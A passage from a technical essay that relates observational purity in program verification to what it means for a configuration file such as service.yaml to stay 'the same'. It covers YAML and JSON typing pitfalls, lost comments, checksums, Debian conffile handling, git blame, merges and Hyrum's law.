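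This approach lets a verifier reuse existing methods for proving that implementations are equivalent, and it needs no special analysis of secrets. But someone has to supply the pure counterpart and prove the simulation. Naumann left open whether every observationally pure method has a pure counterpart that a programmer could write in the same language.

### A design for JML, and the stricter rule in use

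Equals methods that update a cache are especially awkward for JML because every Java class inherits equals, along with its specification, from the Object class. If JML declares the method pure there, it has to be pure everywhere. Cok and Leavens (2008), in *Extensions of the theory of observational purity and a practical design*, added two labels to JML. A programmer marks hidden fields as "secret" and the observationally pure methods that use them as "query".

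Cok and Leavens mainly change the boundary. Earlier papers draw it around a whole class, but they draw it around a data group, Leino's named set of variables, and give each object its own. Comparing two collections requires comparing their elements, so one call to equals leads to others. Because each object has a separate boundary, these calls don't interfere with each other, as long as no collection contains itself. A class may also have helper methods that expose the cache, provided that only secret and query methods call them. Under the earlier definitions, one such helper would have disqualified the whole class.

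Cok and Leavens also found a gap in the theory. The earlier papers treat a failed assertion as one that never finishes, so they don't account for the possibility that a side effect of checking could make a later assertion false. But in JML's runtime checker, a failed assertion throws an exception, and the program can catch it and continue to further assertions.

Cok and Leavens argue that a verifier that never runs the assertions can treat a query method as a weakly pure method with the same specification, as long as the specification doesn't mention secret fields. Their argument is informal, and they list a formal proof as future work.

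Modifies clauses turned out to be harder. If the specification of equals permits changes to a cache, the specification of every caller must permit them too, as with Leino's revised specification for member. These callers presumably include the method that checks whether a Java HashSet contains an element. Cok and Leavens consider letting any method that isn't pure change any secret field without listing the change in its modifies clause, provided that the invariants still hold. This would not affect outside code, but programmers could no longer assume that a cache stays the same while a method that manages it calls another method. Cok and Leavens had not yet determined whether programmers could work that way.

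They implemented the design in an experimental version of OpenJML, a tool for checking JML specifications. OpenJML's tutorial now gives stricter rules. Its *Pure methods* page lists four kinds of purity, all of which forbid any change to state that existed before the call. A method used in a specification also must not return a newly created object. These rules exclude the caching method f and even Naumann's pureProd, which has no cache.

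### An automatic check for recursive procedures

A recursive procedure calls itself, so a proof that it is pure may need to assume that its own recursive calls are pure. Arora, Komondoor and Ramalingam (2019), in *Checking Observational Purity of Procedures*, found a way to do this without circular reasoning. They use a simpler definition, under which a procedure is observationally pure if it always returns the same value for the same argument, whatever other code runs between calls. Their main example computes factorials and remembers the last answer:

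```
g := -1
lastN := 0

factCache(n):
    if n <= 1: return 1
    if g != -1 and n = lastN: return g
    g := n * factCache(n - 1)
    lastN := n
    return g
```

After a call to factCache(4), for instance, g is 24 and lastN is 4. A verifier could try to prove that the procedure always returns n!, but somebody would have to tell it so, and it would need to reason about factorials. Arora and colleagues avoid both by replacing the recursive call with F(n − 1), where F is an unknown mathematical function. The invariant can mention F as well:

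g = −1 or g = lastN × F(lastN − 1).

If n is at most 1, the procedure returns 1. If the answer is in the cache, then n = lastN, and by the invariant, g is n × F(n − 1). Otherwise, the procedure computes n × F(n − 1). The result is therefore the same whether or not the cache contains it, and the prover doesn't need to know what F is.

The checker gives a theorem prover two tasks. It must show that the invariant holds at the start, before each recursive call and at the end. It must also show that no two runs satisfy

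n₁ = n₂ and r₁ ≠ r₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the arguments and r₁ and r₂ are the results. To show that assuming F isn't circular, Arora and colleagues consider the earliest point at which anything could go wrong. All the recursive calls before that point behaved correctly, so replacing them with F was legitimate, and the prover would have found the fault.

Arora and colleagues tested the checker on five pure procedures: three versions of the factorial, a Fibonacci procedure and a procedure that finds the order for multiplying a series of matrices that takes the fewest operations. The prover took less than a second on each. The checker correctly rejected several simple impure procedures. They describe the evaluation as "primarily a sanity check". They wrote the invariants by hand, although they also propose a method that sometimes generates them. The checker can reject a pure procedure if the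 invariant is poor. An alternative version, in which the prover had to establish that a suitable F exists, was too slow even for simple examples.

The 2019 paper uses a programming language with no pointers and no dynamically created objects, and it assumes that calls never overlap. These restrictions remove much of what makes the problem hard in Java. The paper describes its notion of purity as the same as that of Barnett and colleagues, but the two differ on leak(). The caching method f returns x² for every x whether or not its class contains leak(), so f is pure under the 2019 definition in both cases, whereas adding leak() makes it impure under Barnett and colleagues' definition.

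### A definition based on substitution

Bao and Rompf (2025), in *Type, Ability, and Effect Systems*, define purity without a class, a table or a simulation relation. A term t is observationally pure if, for every program context P and every new variable x,

let x = t in P[x] ≃ P[t].

The program on the left evaluates t once, before anything else, and reuses the result, while the program on the right evaluates t wherever it appears in P, which may be several times or never. The symbol ≃ means that either both programs finish or neither does, and that their results are the same if they are simple values such as numbers. A term is therefore pure if evaluating it once or many times makes no detectable difference.

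This is stricter than weak purity in some ways. A term that runs forever is impure, because P might never evaluate it. Creating an object is impure too. If a program creates a memory cell containing 0, adds 1 to it and reads it, the answer is 1. If it creates a new cell for each of those steps, it adds 1 to one cell and reads 0 from another. Reading a variable is impure if the program might change the variable in the meantime. But a term that creates a cell, changes it and returns only the number inside is pure, because nothing else can reach the cell.

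The definitions therefore disagree about some simple cases:

| Definition | Returns a new object | Updates a hidden cache | Reads a variable that other code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak purity | pure | impure | pure |
| Barnett and colleagues | pure | pure, if no method of the class exposes the cache | pure |
| Arora and colleagues | not possible in their language | pure | impure |
| Bao and Rompf | impure | pure, if no context can reach the cache | impure |

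The definitions differ in the last column because they serve different purposes. An assertion must not disturb the program, and reading a variable doesn't disturb it. Arora and colleagues want to let a compiler store a procedure's results and skip repeated calls, which fails if the result depends on a variable that has since changed. Every definition based on what other code can detect allows a hidden cache. Bao and Rompf write that what counts as pure "always depends on which aspects one is able to observe".

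### What the guarantee leaves out

Barnett and colleagues ignore memory use, power consumption, the timing of garbage collection, and the exceptions that a program throws when it runs out of memory. Their model has unlimited memory, but on a real machine, an assertion that keeps adding entries to a cache could crash a program that would otherwise have finished. They also consider only programs that run one thread at a time and runs that finish.

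Some differences are visible but harmless because of how programs use them. Cok and Leavens give the example of Java's hash codes, numbers that a program computes from objects to find them quickly. Even a weakly pure assertion can change these numbers, because it changes what is in memory. A well-written program relies only on the rule that equal objects have equal hash codes, which still holds. The existing theory has no good way to express this, because it tests whether open state is the same rather than whether the properties that other code relies on still hold.

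The most demanding assumption is that outside code respects the boundary. Making t a private field doesn't guarantee this, because a method of class C could still return a pointer to the table, and other classes could then count its entries or write 3 → 10 into it. Banerjee and Naumann (2005), in *Ownership Confinement Ensures Representation Independence for Object-Oriented Programs*, point out that when code can share references to data that may change, outside code can in general tell two implementations of a class apart. Languages and verifiers therefore need additional rules about which objects may hold such references, and every proof of observational purity outside a class relies on these rules or an equivalent. A program can detect the cache if it breaks the rules, or if it is written in a language such as C that lets it compute addresses and read the memory there. A file on disk has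 no enforced boundary.

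## Five senses in which a configuration file can stay the same

Whoever writes a class chooses the abstraction function for its private table, and every method has to follow it. Nobody can make that choice for every use of service.yaml. A backup program copies its bytes, a reviewer reads its text and comments, and the service loads three settings from it. The same edit can change the file for one of these uses and leave it the same for another.

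To make this precise, let f be a function that takes a file and returns whatever a given observer gets from it. Two files A and B are the same for that observer if

f(A) = f(B).

Two versions of a configuration file count as the same under a function f if f gives the same result for both. If f is an abstraction function, this is the condition for a benevolent side effect. Any other function also gives a consistent rule, because equality of results is always an equivalence relation: a file matches itself, order doesn't matter, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Five functions cover most of what people mean when they call a configuration file unchanged.

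| Level of sameness | What f returns | What f ignores |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same bytes | the bytes | nothing |
| 2. Same text apart from layout | keys, values, quotation marks and comments, in order and with their nesting | blank lines, extra spaces, the width of the indentation |
| 3. Same parsed content | a tree of keys and values, with each value still a string of characters | also comments, key order and quotation marks |
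| 4. Same typed values | the same tree after a named parser has turned each value into text, a number, true, false or null | also different spellings of one value |
| 5. Same behaviour | everything a named program does after loading the file | whatever the program doesn't use |

Level 2 needs some care in YAML, where indentation shows which settings belong under which heading. Indenting a whole block by four spaces instead of two changes only the layout, but indenting a single line may move it under a different heading, which level 2 counts as a change.

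At level 3, quoted "1.10" and unquoted 1.10 give the same four characters. Under the YAML 1.2 specification, a parser marks each value as quoted or unquoted before deciding its type, so a stricter version of this level could compare those marks too. That comparison would flag the removal of quotation marks from "NO", but also from a harmless value such as "web".

### What each edit to service.yaml preserves

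The table excludes the change to replicas that the user asked for and shows how seven other edits affect the rest of the file.

| Edit | Bytes | Text apart from layout | Parsed content | Typed values | Behaviour of the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a blank line after the comment | changed | same | same | same | same |
| Put country before version | changed | changed | same | same | same, if the service ignores key order |
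| Write '1.10' instead of "1.10" | changed | changed | same | same | same |
| Delete the comment | changed | changed | same | same | same |
| Write 1.10 without quotation marks | changed | changed | same | changed to the number 1.1 | changed, if the service looks up release 1.10 |
| Write NO without quotation marks | changed | changed | same | changed to false under YAML 1.1 rules, same under 1.2 | depends on the parser |
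| Delete the country line when "NO" is the service's default | changed | changed | changed | changed | same in this release |

The two edits that remove quotation marks are dangerous because a YAML parser guesses the type of an unquoted value from its appearance. Quotation marks turn off the guessing, so version and country both load from the original file as text. The guessing rules are called a schema in YAML, a term that YAMLScript's *The YS Core YAML-Schema* (2025) calls "a bit of unfortunate history". This kind of schema is unrelated to the structure of names and nesting that a schema migration changes.

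If 1.10 is written without quotation marks, the parser matches it against a list of patterns and reads it as a decimal number. In YAML's specification, the standard form of such a number drops trailing zeros, so 1.10 and 1.1 are the same value. This would be fine for a price, but software version 1.10 normally comes after 1.9, so a service that needs 1.10 would get the much older 1.1.

How NO is read depends on the YAML version. *Boolean Language-Independent Type for YAML™ Version 1.1* (Ben-Kiki, Evans and Ingerson, 2005) lists 22 ways to write true and false, including yes, on and NO, and one of its examples is a setting called answer with the value NO. The recommended schema in YAML 1.2 keeps only six of the 22, which are the words true and false in different capitalizations. Under that schema, any unquoted value that matches none of its patterns is text, so NO is read as text.

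Some parsers still use the older YAML 1.1 rules, however. PyYAML's maintainers described the Python library as a YAML 1.1 parser when they released version 6.0.3 in September 2025. A newer Python parser from Posit uses the 1.2 rules. Python programs therefore read the unquoted NO in `country: NO` as false or as text, depending on which of these parsers they use.

Naming the version of YAML isn't always enough either. YAML 1.1 lists the single letters y and n as booleans, but the pattern in PyYAML's source code, as Searchfox reproduces it, leaves them out. A user of SnakeYAML, a Java library, reported the same omission as a bug in *Abbreviated bool values are not parsed as Boolean*, but withdrew the report after finding the behaviour in the documentation. Anyone claiming that two files have the same typed values should therefore name the parser, its version and any options that affect types.

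A program can also determine how each value is read, as when a programmer using the Python library StrictYAML declares the type of each setting in advance. In StrictYAML's *Boolean (Bool)*, the values yes, on, Y and 1 all load as true because the program has declared those settings as true-or-false values. If a program declared country as text, removing the quotation marks around its value would do no harm.

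Because of these differences, a value can change even though every tool follows its own rules. Suppose an agent edits `service.yaml` with a library for YAML 1.2. The library loads the `country` value `"NO"` as text and may write it back without quotation marks, because YAML 1.2 also treats unquoted `NO` as text. If the agent then uses the library to compare the old and new files, the typed values match. But the service uses PyYAML, which loads the new value as `false`.

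A similar problem occurred with Psych, Ruby's YAML library, which treated y and n as ordinary text. *Make 'y' & 'n' into booleans (true/false)* reports that a file Psych produced broke in another language's parser, which followed YAML 1.1 and read y and n as booleans.

One precaution is to copy the original style. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) describes an editing tool that keeps a value's original quotation marks when replacing it, so that a quoted number remains text.

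### Comments as content

PyYAML avoids the typing errors when it both reads and writes service.yaml, but it loses the comment. If a program loads the file, sets replicas to 4 and writes the result with one setting per line, the file becomes

```yaml
country: 'NO'
replicas: 4
version: '1.10'
```

The library has kept the quotation marks around both strings because its own rules would otherwise give them the wrong type. It has also sorted the keys alphabetically. The licence limit is missing because the program loaded the settings into a Python dictionary, which has no place for comments. In an example from PyYAML's documentation, a spider in a game has hit points of [2,6], followed by the comment "2d6", the usual notation for two six-sided dice. The loaded object contains the two numbers but not the comment.

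YAML's specification forbids comments from affecting the data, so losing the comment that contains the limit isn't a format error, and a comparison at level 3 or 4 will never report it. If the owner had written the limit as a setting, such as `max_replicas: 5`, the same comparison would have reported its loss.

Some libraries try to preserve more. ruamel.yaml, which began as a derivative of PyYAML, aims to keep comments, key order and several other features during a round trip, in which a program reads a file into a data structure and writes it out again. One program in its *Examples* changes a person's given name from Alice to Bob, and all four comments survive, including "one of the siblings" on the edited line.

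The result's bytes may still differ, since ruamel.yaml doesn't preserve the individual indentation of list items. According to its documentation, a severe change to the structure, such as deleting a key, can also break the preservation. In the Perl library YAML::PP, users must turn on the options that preserve key order and quoting style, according to its documentation on MetaCPAN.

Even a tool that keeps every comment needs a rule for where to put each one, because YAML doesn't attach comments to particular settings. In service.yaml, the comment warning about the licence limit is directly above version, though it concerns replicas two lines further down. If a tool sorts the keys and moves each comment with the line below it, the warning ends up above version at the bottom of the file, after replicas. Its wording is unchanged, but a person who reads only as far as replicas will miss it.

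### Where one level does not guarantee the next

Identical bytes give identical results at every level in the table, as long as the parser and the program also stay the same. After the byte level, there are several cases where sameness at one level does not imply sameness at all the levels below it.

**A final newline.** Most text files end with a line break, and many editors add one if it is missing. In JSON, another common format for settings, this can't affect the data. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, allows spaces and line breaks before and after the value that makes up a file. It doesn't affect service.yaml either. But YAML also has blocks of text in which line breaks count:

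```yaml
note: |
  text
```

The value of note is the word "text" followed by a line break if this file ends with a line break, and the word alone if the file ends right after the last letter. With |+ in place of |, any blank lines after the text also become part of the value. An edit that affects only layout can therefore change the parsed content. A line that starts with # inside such a block is part of the text, so a tool that deletes every line starting with # would remove data along with the comments.

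**Spellings of a number.** Neither level 3 nor level 4 implies the other. Removing the quotation marks from "1.10" keeps the characters but turns a string into a number. Replacing 11 with 0xB, the same number in base 16, changes the characters but not the value.

**Large integers.** The JSON file `{"id": 9007199254740993}` contains the number 2⁵³ + 1. JSON's grammar allows whole numbers of any length, but many programs store them in double precision, which can't represent every integer this large. Bray notes that these programs will agree exactly on integers from −2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³ − 1.

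*What even is a JSON Number?* explains that browsers are among them. A browser loads the number in the example as 9007199254740992, so it writes the wrong last digit if it saves the file again. For the browser, the typed values in the two files are equal, because both numbers load as 9007199254740992. A parser with exact integers reads two different identifiers, and a database would look up a different record.

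Twitter ran into this problem when its identifiers grew to 64 bits. Its documentation, quoted in Jevko's *Large numbers in JSON* (2022), gives the example 10765432100123456789. The nearest double-precision number is larger by 747. Twitter's API therefore sent each identifier as both a number and text, and Twitter told programmers to use the text. An agent that removed the text as redundant would have removed the only reliable copy. YAML offers even less protection. Under its specification, only integers of up to 32 bits can be expected to survive a round trip through most systems, and a parser may truncate larger ones as long as it gives a warning.

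**Duplicate keys.** The file {"replicas": 3, "replicas": 5} gives the same key twice. Bray recommends unique names but doesn't require them. Many parsers report only the last pair, so replicas is 5. Others reject the file, and some report both pairs. If a tool deletes the first pair, nothing changes for a parser that uses the last one, but a program that used to reject the file will now load it. The parsed content in level 3 therefore also depends on the parser when keys are duplicated.

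In October 2025, a reader complained that the recommendation contradicts JSON's other official description, which doesn't restrict names in this way. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) records that the complaint failed.

Some developers duplicate names on purpose, because JSON has no comments. The security company Bishop Fox encountered some who stored a description of a field under its name and then repeated the name with the actual value. This works only with a parser that uses the last pair, and loading and saving the file with such a parser deletes the description.

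YAML forbids duplicate keys, but a parser may have to determine the keys' types to find duplicates. In an example from the specification, 0o13 and 0xB are both the number eleven, written in base 8 and base 16. A parser that compares them as text treats them as two different keys.

**Key order.** Neither YAML nor JSON gives any meaning to the order of keys. Under the YAML specification, anyone who needs an order should use a list. But JSON libraries differ in whether they reveal the order to a program, as Bray observes. Suppose a deployment tool reads

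{"build": "make", "deploy": "push"}

and runs the steps in the order in which its library returns them. After an agent sorts the keys in reverse, the typed values are the same, but the tool deploys the program before building it. The deployment tool is at fault for relying on something the format doesn't promise. Its owner still has a broken deployment.

### Reformatting and equivalent rewriting

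A tool that reformats a file is meant to keep its parsed content, whereas equivalent rewriting is meant to keep only the program's behaviour. Putting country before version is a mild form of rewriting, because it keeps the parsed content too. Other rewrites change what a parser returns, or how parts of the file depend on each other, and rely on the program behaving as before.

Reformatting has a considerable advantage because, if two files have the same typed values under a given parser, every program that uses only those values will treat them alike, including programs not yet written. Anyone can check that the values match by parsing both files, without knowing what the settings are for. Tools exist for comparisons at several of the levels. A claim that behaviour is unchanged covers one program in one release, and checking it requires knowing what the program does with each setting, including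 missing ones.

Consider a file in which two parts of a service have the same limits:

```yaml
web:
  limits: {cpu: 2, memory: 4}
worker:
  limits: {cpu: 2, memory: 4}
```

An agent might replace the repetition with an anchor, which gives a block a name, and an alias, which refers back to it:

```yaml
web:
  limits: &shared {cpu: 2, memory: 4}
worker:
  limits: *shared
```

Under YAML's definition of equality, the two files have equal content because each key has an equal value in both, so a comparison of typed values would find no difference. However, an alias refers to the same object, not to an equal copy. PyYAML's documentation, for example, uses an alias to show that a hero holds a single sword in both hands. In the rewritten file, web and worker likewise share one set of limits, so if the service raises the memory for web to 8 after loading the file, worker gets 8 as well.

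The same thing happens if a person edits the file next month. Changing web's memory from 4 to 8 affects only web in the original file, but both parts in the rewritten version. An editing tool may make a similar mistake in the other direction. Davineni tested whether the tool refused edits it couldn't make safely, and it failed on aliases. When asked to change a value defined through an alias, it edited the line with the anchor.

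Equality of typed values is therefore not a congruence, in Barnett and colleagues' sense, with respect to later edits. The two versions of the limits match when the agent finishes, but applying the same edit to both then produces files that don't match.

Removing a setting that equals the default carries a different risk. Suppose the current release of the service uses "NO" for country whenever the file doesn't give one. An agent notices this and deletes the line as unnecessary. Let A be the original file, B the shorter one, and P₁ the function that gives the behaviour of the current release. Then

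P₁(A) = P₁(B).

If the next release, P₂, changes the default to "SE", the service keeps its Norwegian settings with A but switches to Swedish ones with B, so P₂(A) ≠ P₂(B). The edit was correct when the agent made it, and a test that day would have passed. The fault appears during an upgrade, perhaps months later, although nobody has touched the file since. The developers who changed the default may have assumed that anyone who needed "NO" had written it in the file, as this user had.

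Leaving defaults out can be reasonable. A shorter file is easier to read, and an owner may want to follow the developers' recommendations as they change. If the next release replaces an insecure default with a safe one, a file that omits the setting gets the improvement, but stating the old value would block it. An agent that writes out every default to make a file more explicit therefore also takes a risk. A stated value and an omitted one express different intentions, even when they have the same effect today. After the deletion, nobody can tell from the file whether its owner chose Norway or never thought about it.

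An agent might instead blank the value, leaving the line as `country:` with nothing after it. YAML 1.2's recommended schema reads this value as null. Under the specification, a key with a null value is different from a missing key, and a program may apply its default in one case and report an error in the other.

A parser's defaults can also change. PyPI's *ruamel.yaml* page warns that, from version 0.11.0, one of the library's loaders distinguishes between YAML 1.1 and 1.2, which may cause compatibility problems. If a file contains `country: NO` without quotation marks, such an upgrade can change the value from false to text even though the file's bytes stay the same. With quotation marks, the value is text under both versions. A tool that removes the quotation marks because the current parser doesn't need them is therefore also removing a setting equal to the default, since the parser must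 then guess the type they stated.

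## Who notices when only the bytes change

A single proof of observational purity covers all code outside a class, including code not yet written, because access rules enforce the class boundary. No such boundary protects service.yaml. Any program with permission to open the file can hash it, count its lines or check when it was last saved. Anyone who claims that a change of form is invisible therefore has to show it separately for each observer.

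*Applying Purity To The Imperative World*, an essay for programmers, defines an effect as "a change in the environment that can be witnessed by other code". Even a pure function changes memory and processor registers, so a debugger can detect what ordinary code can't. Similarly, many programs that handle configuration files can detect changes that leave the settings the same, because they work with the bytes and never load the settings.

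### Checksums and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, and one extra space is almost certain to produce a different string. A program that verifies a checksum compares the file's current hash with one recorded earlier. For a digital signature, the signer signs the hash with a secret key so that others can confirm who approved the file. If an agent adds a blank line to a signed file, verification fails, and the agent can't repair the signature without the key. It could update a recorded checksum, but the record would then no longer show that the file is the one its owner approved.

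GitHub's *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* describes a large failure of this kind. On January 30, 2023, the company upgraded the program that packs source code into archives for download, and the new version used a different copy of the compression software. The files inside each archive were identical, but the compressed bytes differed slightly, which changed the hashes. Many projects had recorded the old hashes, and their software stopped when the new ones didn't match, since a mismatch could also mean that the code had been tampered with.

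The change broke "a huge number" of projects that use the build tool Bazel, according to *How GitHub's upgrade broke Bazel builds* (2023). GitHub soon reversed it. In *Stability of git-archive, breaking (?) the Github universe, and a possible solution*, Schwartz (2023) attributed the reversal to "widespread breakage" and the lack of advance warning.

GitHub had known that the compression would change, and its staff had long believed they shouldn't guarantee stable bytes, but they hadn't expected so many people to rely on that stability. The company then promised to keep the archives byte-for-byte stable for at least a year and to give six months' notice of any later change.

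When a user asks for a change to service.yaml, the file's hash will change anyway, so an extra blank line makes no difference to a checksum. The risk is greater when an agent also tidies a file that nobody asked it to edit.

### How Debian detects edited configuration files

Debian, a version of Linux, distributes programs as packages, many of which include configuration files for users to edit. An upgrade has to preserve those edits. Debian's *Configuration file handling (from old Packaging Manual)* explains how the package installer, dpkg, does this. It stores an MD5 hash of each such file as the last version of the package supplied it, and during an upgrade it makes two comparisons:

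| | New package has the same file as the last one | New package has a different file |
|---|---|---|
| Installed file matches the stored hash | dpkg leaves it alone | dpkg installs the new file |
| Installed file doesn't match | dpkg keeps the installed file | dpkg asks the user |

dpkg's comparison ignores what the bytes mean, so dpkg doesn't need to understand each program's file format. But this also means it can't tell whether an edit added a setting or only a space.

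Suppose the package for a service includes a file called logging.yaml, which nobody has edited. An agent changes replicas in service.yaml and also aligns the values in logging.yaml. Months later, the package's maintainers release a new logging.yaml that stops the service from writing passwords to its log. Without the agent's edit, dpkg would have installed the new file, but now it prompts the user to decide what to do.

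*Everything you need to know about conffiles* (Hertzog, 2010) reproduces dpkg's prompt, which describes the file as modified "by you or by a script" and keeps the installed version by default. If the user accepts the default, dpkg saves the new file under a name ending in .dpkg-dist, which the service doesn't read, and the passwords continue to go into the log.

The consequences can be worse when nobody is there to answer. Ubuntu, which is based on Debian, installs security updates automatically, once a day by default, according to Ubuntu's *Automatic updates*. The Launchpad bug report *conffile_prompt check incomplete on multiple conffiles* records a test in which someone edited one configuration file of the telephone software Asterisk, and the automatic upgrade failed at the question. A corrected version of the updater did not upgrade the package.

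The updater's instructions, *Unattended upgrades*, say that it checks for such questions before installing anything and holds back any package that would raise one. A few extra spaces can therefore keep a security fix off a machine, and the user might not find out. According to Launchpad's *unattended-upgrades should tell the user (via motd) when security updates are held*, the login message showed the number of available security updates, but users who knew that updates install themselves had no reason to worry about it. Ubuntu's developers have since added a count of held-back packages.

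An administrator can tell dpkg to always keep the installed file. The updater then stops holding packages back, and the program gets its security fix, but changes to the settings supplied with the package still don't take effect.

Debian tells maintainers not to let a package's own scripts modify these configuration files, because dpkg would then give the user "confusing and possibly dangerous options". An agent that tidies one of them creates the same situation. By default, dpkg also doesn't replace a configuration file that a user or script has deleted, because in some programs a missing file has an effect that no setting can reproduce. If an agent moves the settings elsewhere and deletes the old file, later upgrades won't restore it by default, just as if the user had deleted it.

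### Programs that react to a write

File-integrity monitors such as AIDE and Tripwire help administrators detect intruders by recording the hashes of important files and reporting any file whose hash changes. An intruder who alters a setting and an agent that realigns a column both trigger a report, and somebody has to investigate. If most reports are about spacing, people may stop reading them closely.

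Monitors can also record when a program last wrote to a file, so saving the same bytes may trigger a report. The build tool make uses these times too, and rebuilds whatever depends on a file whose time is newer than the last build, even if the contents are the same.

Some services have the operating system notify them when a file changes, and then reload it. Depending on the service, a reload may close connections or discard a setting that an administrator changed temporarily in memory. An agent that saves a file, notices a misaligned line, fixes it and saves the file again causes two reloads, although the settings never changed.

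A service can also reload a file before it has been completely saved. Many programs save a file by emptying it and then writing the new contents. A service that reads service.yaml when only the first two lines have been written gets a valid file with a version but no country or replicas, and may use its defaults for both. If the last line were `replicas: 12`, a service that read the file one character too early would load replicas as 1. A partial JSON file usually fails to load because the closing bracket is missing, which is easier to notice than a wrong number.

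A service that reads a file while it is being rewritten may get something that matches neither the old version nor the new one, even if those two are equivalent. The usual remedy is to write the new contents to a temporary file and then rename it to replace the old one. On Linux and similar systems, a program that opens the file gets either the complete old version or the complete new one. But the replacement is a different file under the same name. Its owner or permissions may differ, and a program that was watching the old file may miss later edits.

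### A hidden cache that another thread reads

Incomplete writes cause the same problem in memory. Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share data. Barnett and colleagues limit their theory to programs with one thread. With more than one, the side effects that this literature treats as harmless can cause harm. For example, Leino's membership test removes an element from a set and then adds it back. If a second thread checks for the element between those steps, it gets "false".

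Naumann's method memoProd, which remembers its last argument in arg and its last product in farg, has a similar weakness. Suppose the factor is 2 and the last call was memoProd(5), so arg is 5 and farg is 10. One thread now calls memoProd(10), which has to change arg to 10 and farg to 20. There are two possible orders:

| Field written first | Call by a second thread before the other write | Result | Correct answer |
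|---|---|---|---|
| arg | memoProd(10) | 10 | 20 |
| farg | memoProd(5) | 20 | 10 |

Neither order is safe. Making the fields private doesn't help, because the second thread reads them through the class's own method. The programmer needs a lock, which makes one thread wait until the other has finished.

A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory without such coordination and at least one of them writes. Programmers call a race "benign" if they believe that it can't affect the result. The standard example is Java's String class, which computes a string's hash code on first use and stores it in a field without a lock. Two threads may both do the computation, but they get the same number, and Java never exposes half of a number of this size. A programmer might therefore write

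```
hashCode():
    if h = 0:
        h := compute()
    return h
```

where 0 means that the program hasn't computed the code yet. This version is wrong. It reads h twice, and Java's rules for shared memory allow the first read to give the stored number and the second to give 0, because the compiler and processor may reorder the reads. The method would then return 0. The real class avoids this by copying the field into a local variable and using only the copy.

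The same repair would not be enough in C or C++. Their standards leave the behaviour of a program with a data race on an ordinary variable undefined, so a compiler may optimize the code on the assumption that no other thread interferes. The programmer has to declare the variable atomic so that threads can share it safely. Whether a hidden write is benign can therefore depend on the language's rules for threads, even when every thread would write the same value.

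An agent that reformats a file can overwrite someone else's edit. Suppose it loads service.yaml, a colleague then changes the version from "1.10" to "1.11", and the agent saves its reformatted copy. The version goes back to "1.10". If the agent compares the file it loaded with the file it saved, the settings will match, so the comparison won't reveal the lost edit.

### Version history, merges and people

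Git, a version-control program, stores a project's history as commits, each recording a set of changes. Its git blame command shows which commit last changed each line. Suppose somebody set country to "NO" in a commit with the message "Norwegian contract, see legal before changing". If an agent later replaces the double quotation marks with single ones, git blame shows the agent's commit for that line instead. The original message is still in the history, but a person has to know to look further back.

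A formatter can reformat thousands of lines across a project at once. *Exclude linting & formatting commits when running Git blame* (2020) reports that people often give this as their main reason for not running a formatter on older code, where the history serves as documentation.

Reformatting also makes it harder to combine work. Suppose a colleague changes version to "1.11" on a separate branch, which is a parallel copy of the project, while the agent changes replicas from 5 to 4. Git can merge the two edits automatically because there is an unchanged line between them. But if the agent has also put single quotation marks around the version, both branches have changed the same line. Git then stops the merge until a person chooses which line to keep, and the upgrade is lost if they choose the agent's.

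People and simple scripts may also depend on layout. A colleague may know that the licence warning is at the top of the file, and a written procedure may refer to settings by their position. A script might change the number of replicas by replacing line 4 of service.yaml. If an agent adds a blank line after the comment, line 4 becomes the country, and the script overwrites it the next time it runs. Software can also treat comments as instructions. For example, certain comments make yamllint, a style checker for YAML files, skip a check, so moving one to another line can change which lines it checks.

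### Hyrum's law

The general principle is known as Hyrum's law. Google's book on software engineering states that once an API, the interface through which one program uses another, has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the contract promises. Titus Winters named the law after his colleague Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who found that even the simplest change to a library could cause a failure in some distant system.

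The book's example is the order in which a program lists the elements of a set stored in a hash table. Most programmers know that the order isn't guaranteed, but some write code that relies on it anyway. Some languages randomize the order to prevent this. Even then, some code uses the random order as a crude source of random numbers and would break if the order became predictable.

The law is a rule of thumb from experience with very large systems, and it applies only when there are enough users. It fits GitHub's archives well, but a settings file on one machine may have only three readers, all of which ignore spacing. Still, the law shows why "the format doesn't promise this" is a weak defence for changing the form. Blank lines have no meaning in YAML, but the script that edits line 4 still depends on them.

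### Telling an observer to ignore form

Some observers can be configured to ignore a change of form. Since Git 2.23, git blame has had an option, --ignore-revs-file, that takes a list of commits to skip. Git then attributes each affected line to an earlier commit, so the message about the Norwegian contract reappears. A contributor to Black, a Python code formatter, argued that cluttered attribution "used to be a valid argument" against automatic formatting but no longer is.

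That is true only if the formatting is in a commit of its own, because skipping a commit that also changes replicas would hide the author of that change. PyData Sphinx Theme's *Ignore formatting commits with git blame* describes a procedure in which developers submit the formatting as a separate proposal and merge it without squashing its commits into one. They then add the formatting commits' identifiers to the list in a second proposal.

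Somebody also has to decide which commits qualify. The list for Blender, a 3D graphics program, allows automated changes only if they are "strictly" without functional effect, but it also allows large corrections to comments. Developers have to run a configuration command to use the list on their own machines. The list corrects attribution but doesn't address merge conflicts or checksums.

GitHub recommends that people who only need the same files request an archive by commit identifier, which depends on the files and not on how GitHub compresses them. Adding a blank line to one of the files would still change the identifier.

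The problem hardly arises when a file has only one reader. A program may keep its window positions in a file that no other program opens, or an agent may create a temporary file for its own calculations. Either can rewrite its file in any form it can read back. But a file that looks private may still be in a backup or a folder that syncs with another machine, so the claim that it has only one reader needs checking.

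### A test that depends on a list

For one observer, files A and B are the same if f(A) = f(B). With n observers, each has its own function, and a change from A to B is benevolent relative to the list if

fᵢ(A) = fᵢ(B) for every i from 1 to n.

Adding an observer to the list can turn a pass into a failure, but never the reverse. The table applies the test to two small edits to service.yaml, with no other change to the file:

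| Observer | Blank line after the comment | '1.10' instead of "1.10" |
|---|---|---|
| The service, when it next starts | same | same |
| A program with a recorded checksum | changed | changed |
| git blame on the version line | same | changed |
| The script that replaces line 4 | changed | same |

If the service is the only observer, both edits are benevolent. If the script is also an observer, only the change of quotation marks is benevolent. If the checksum program is an observer, neither edit is benevolent.

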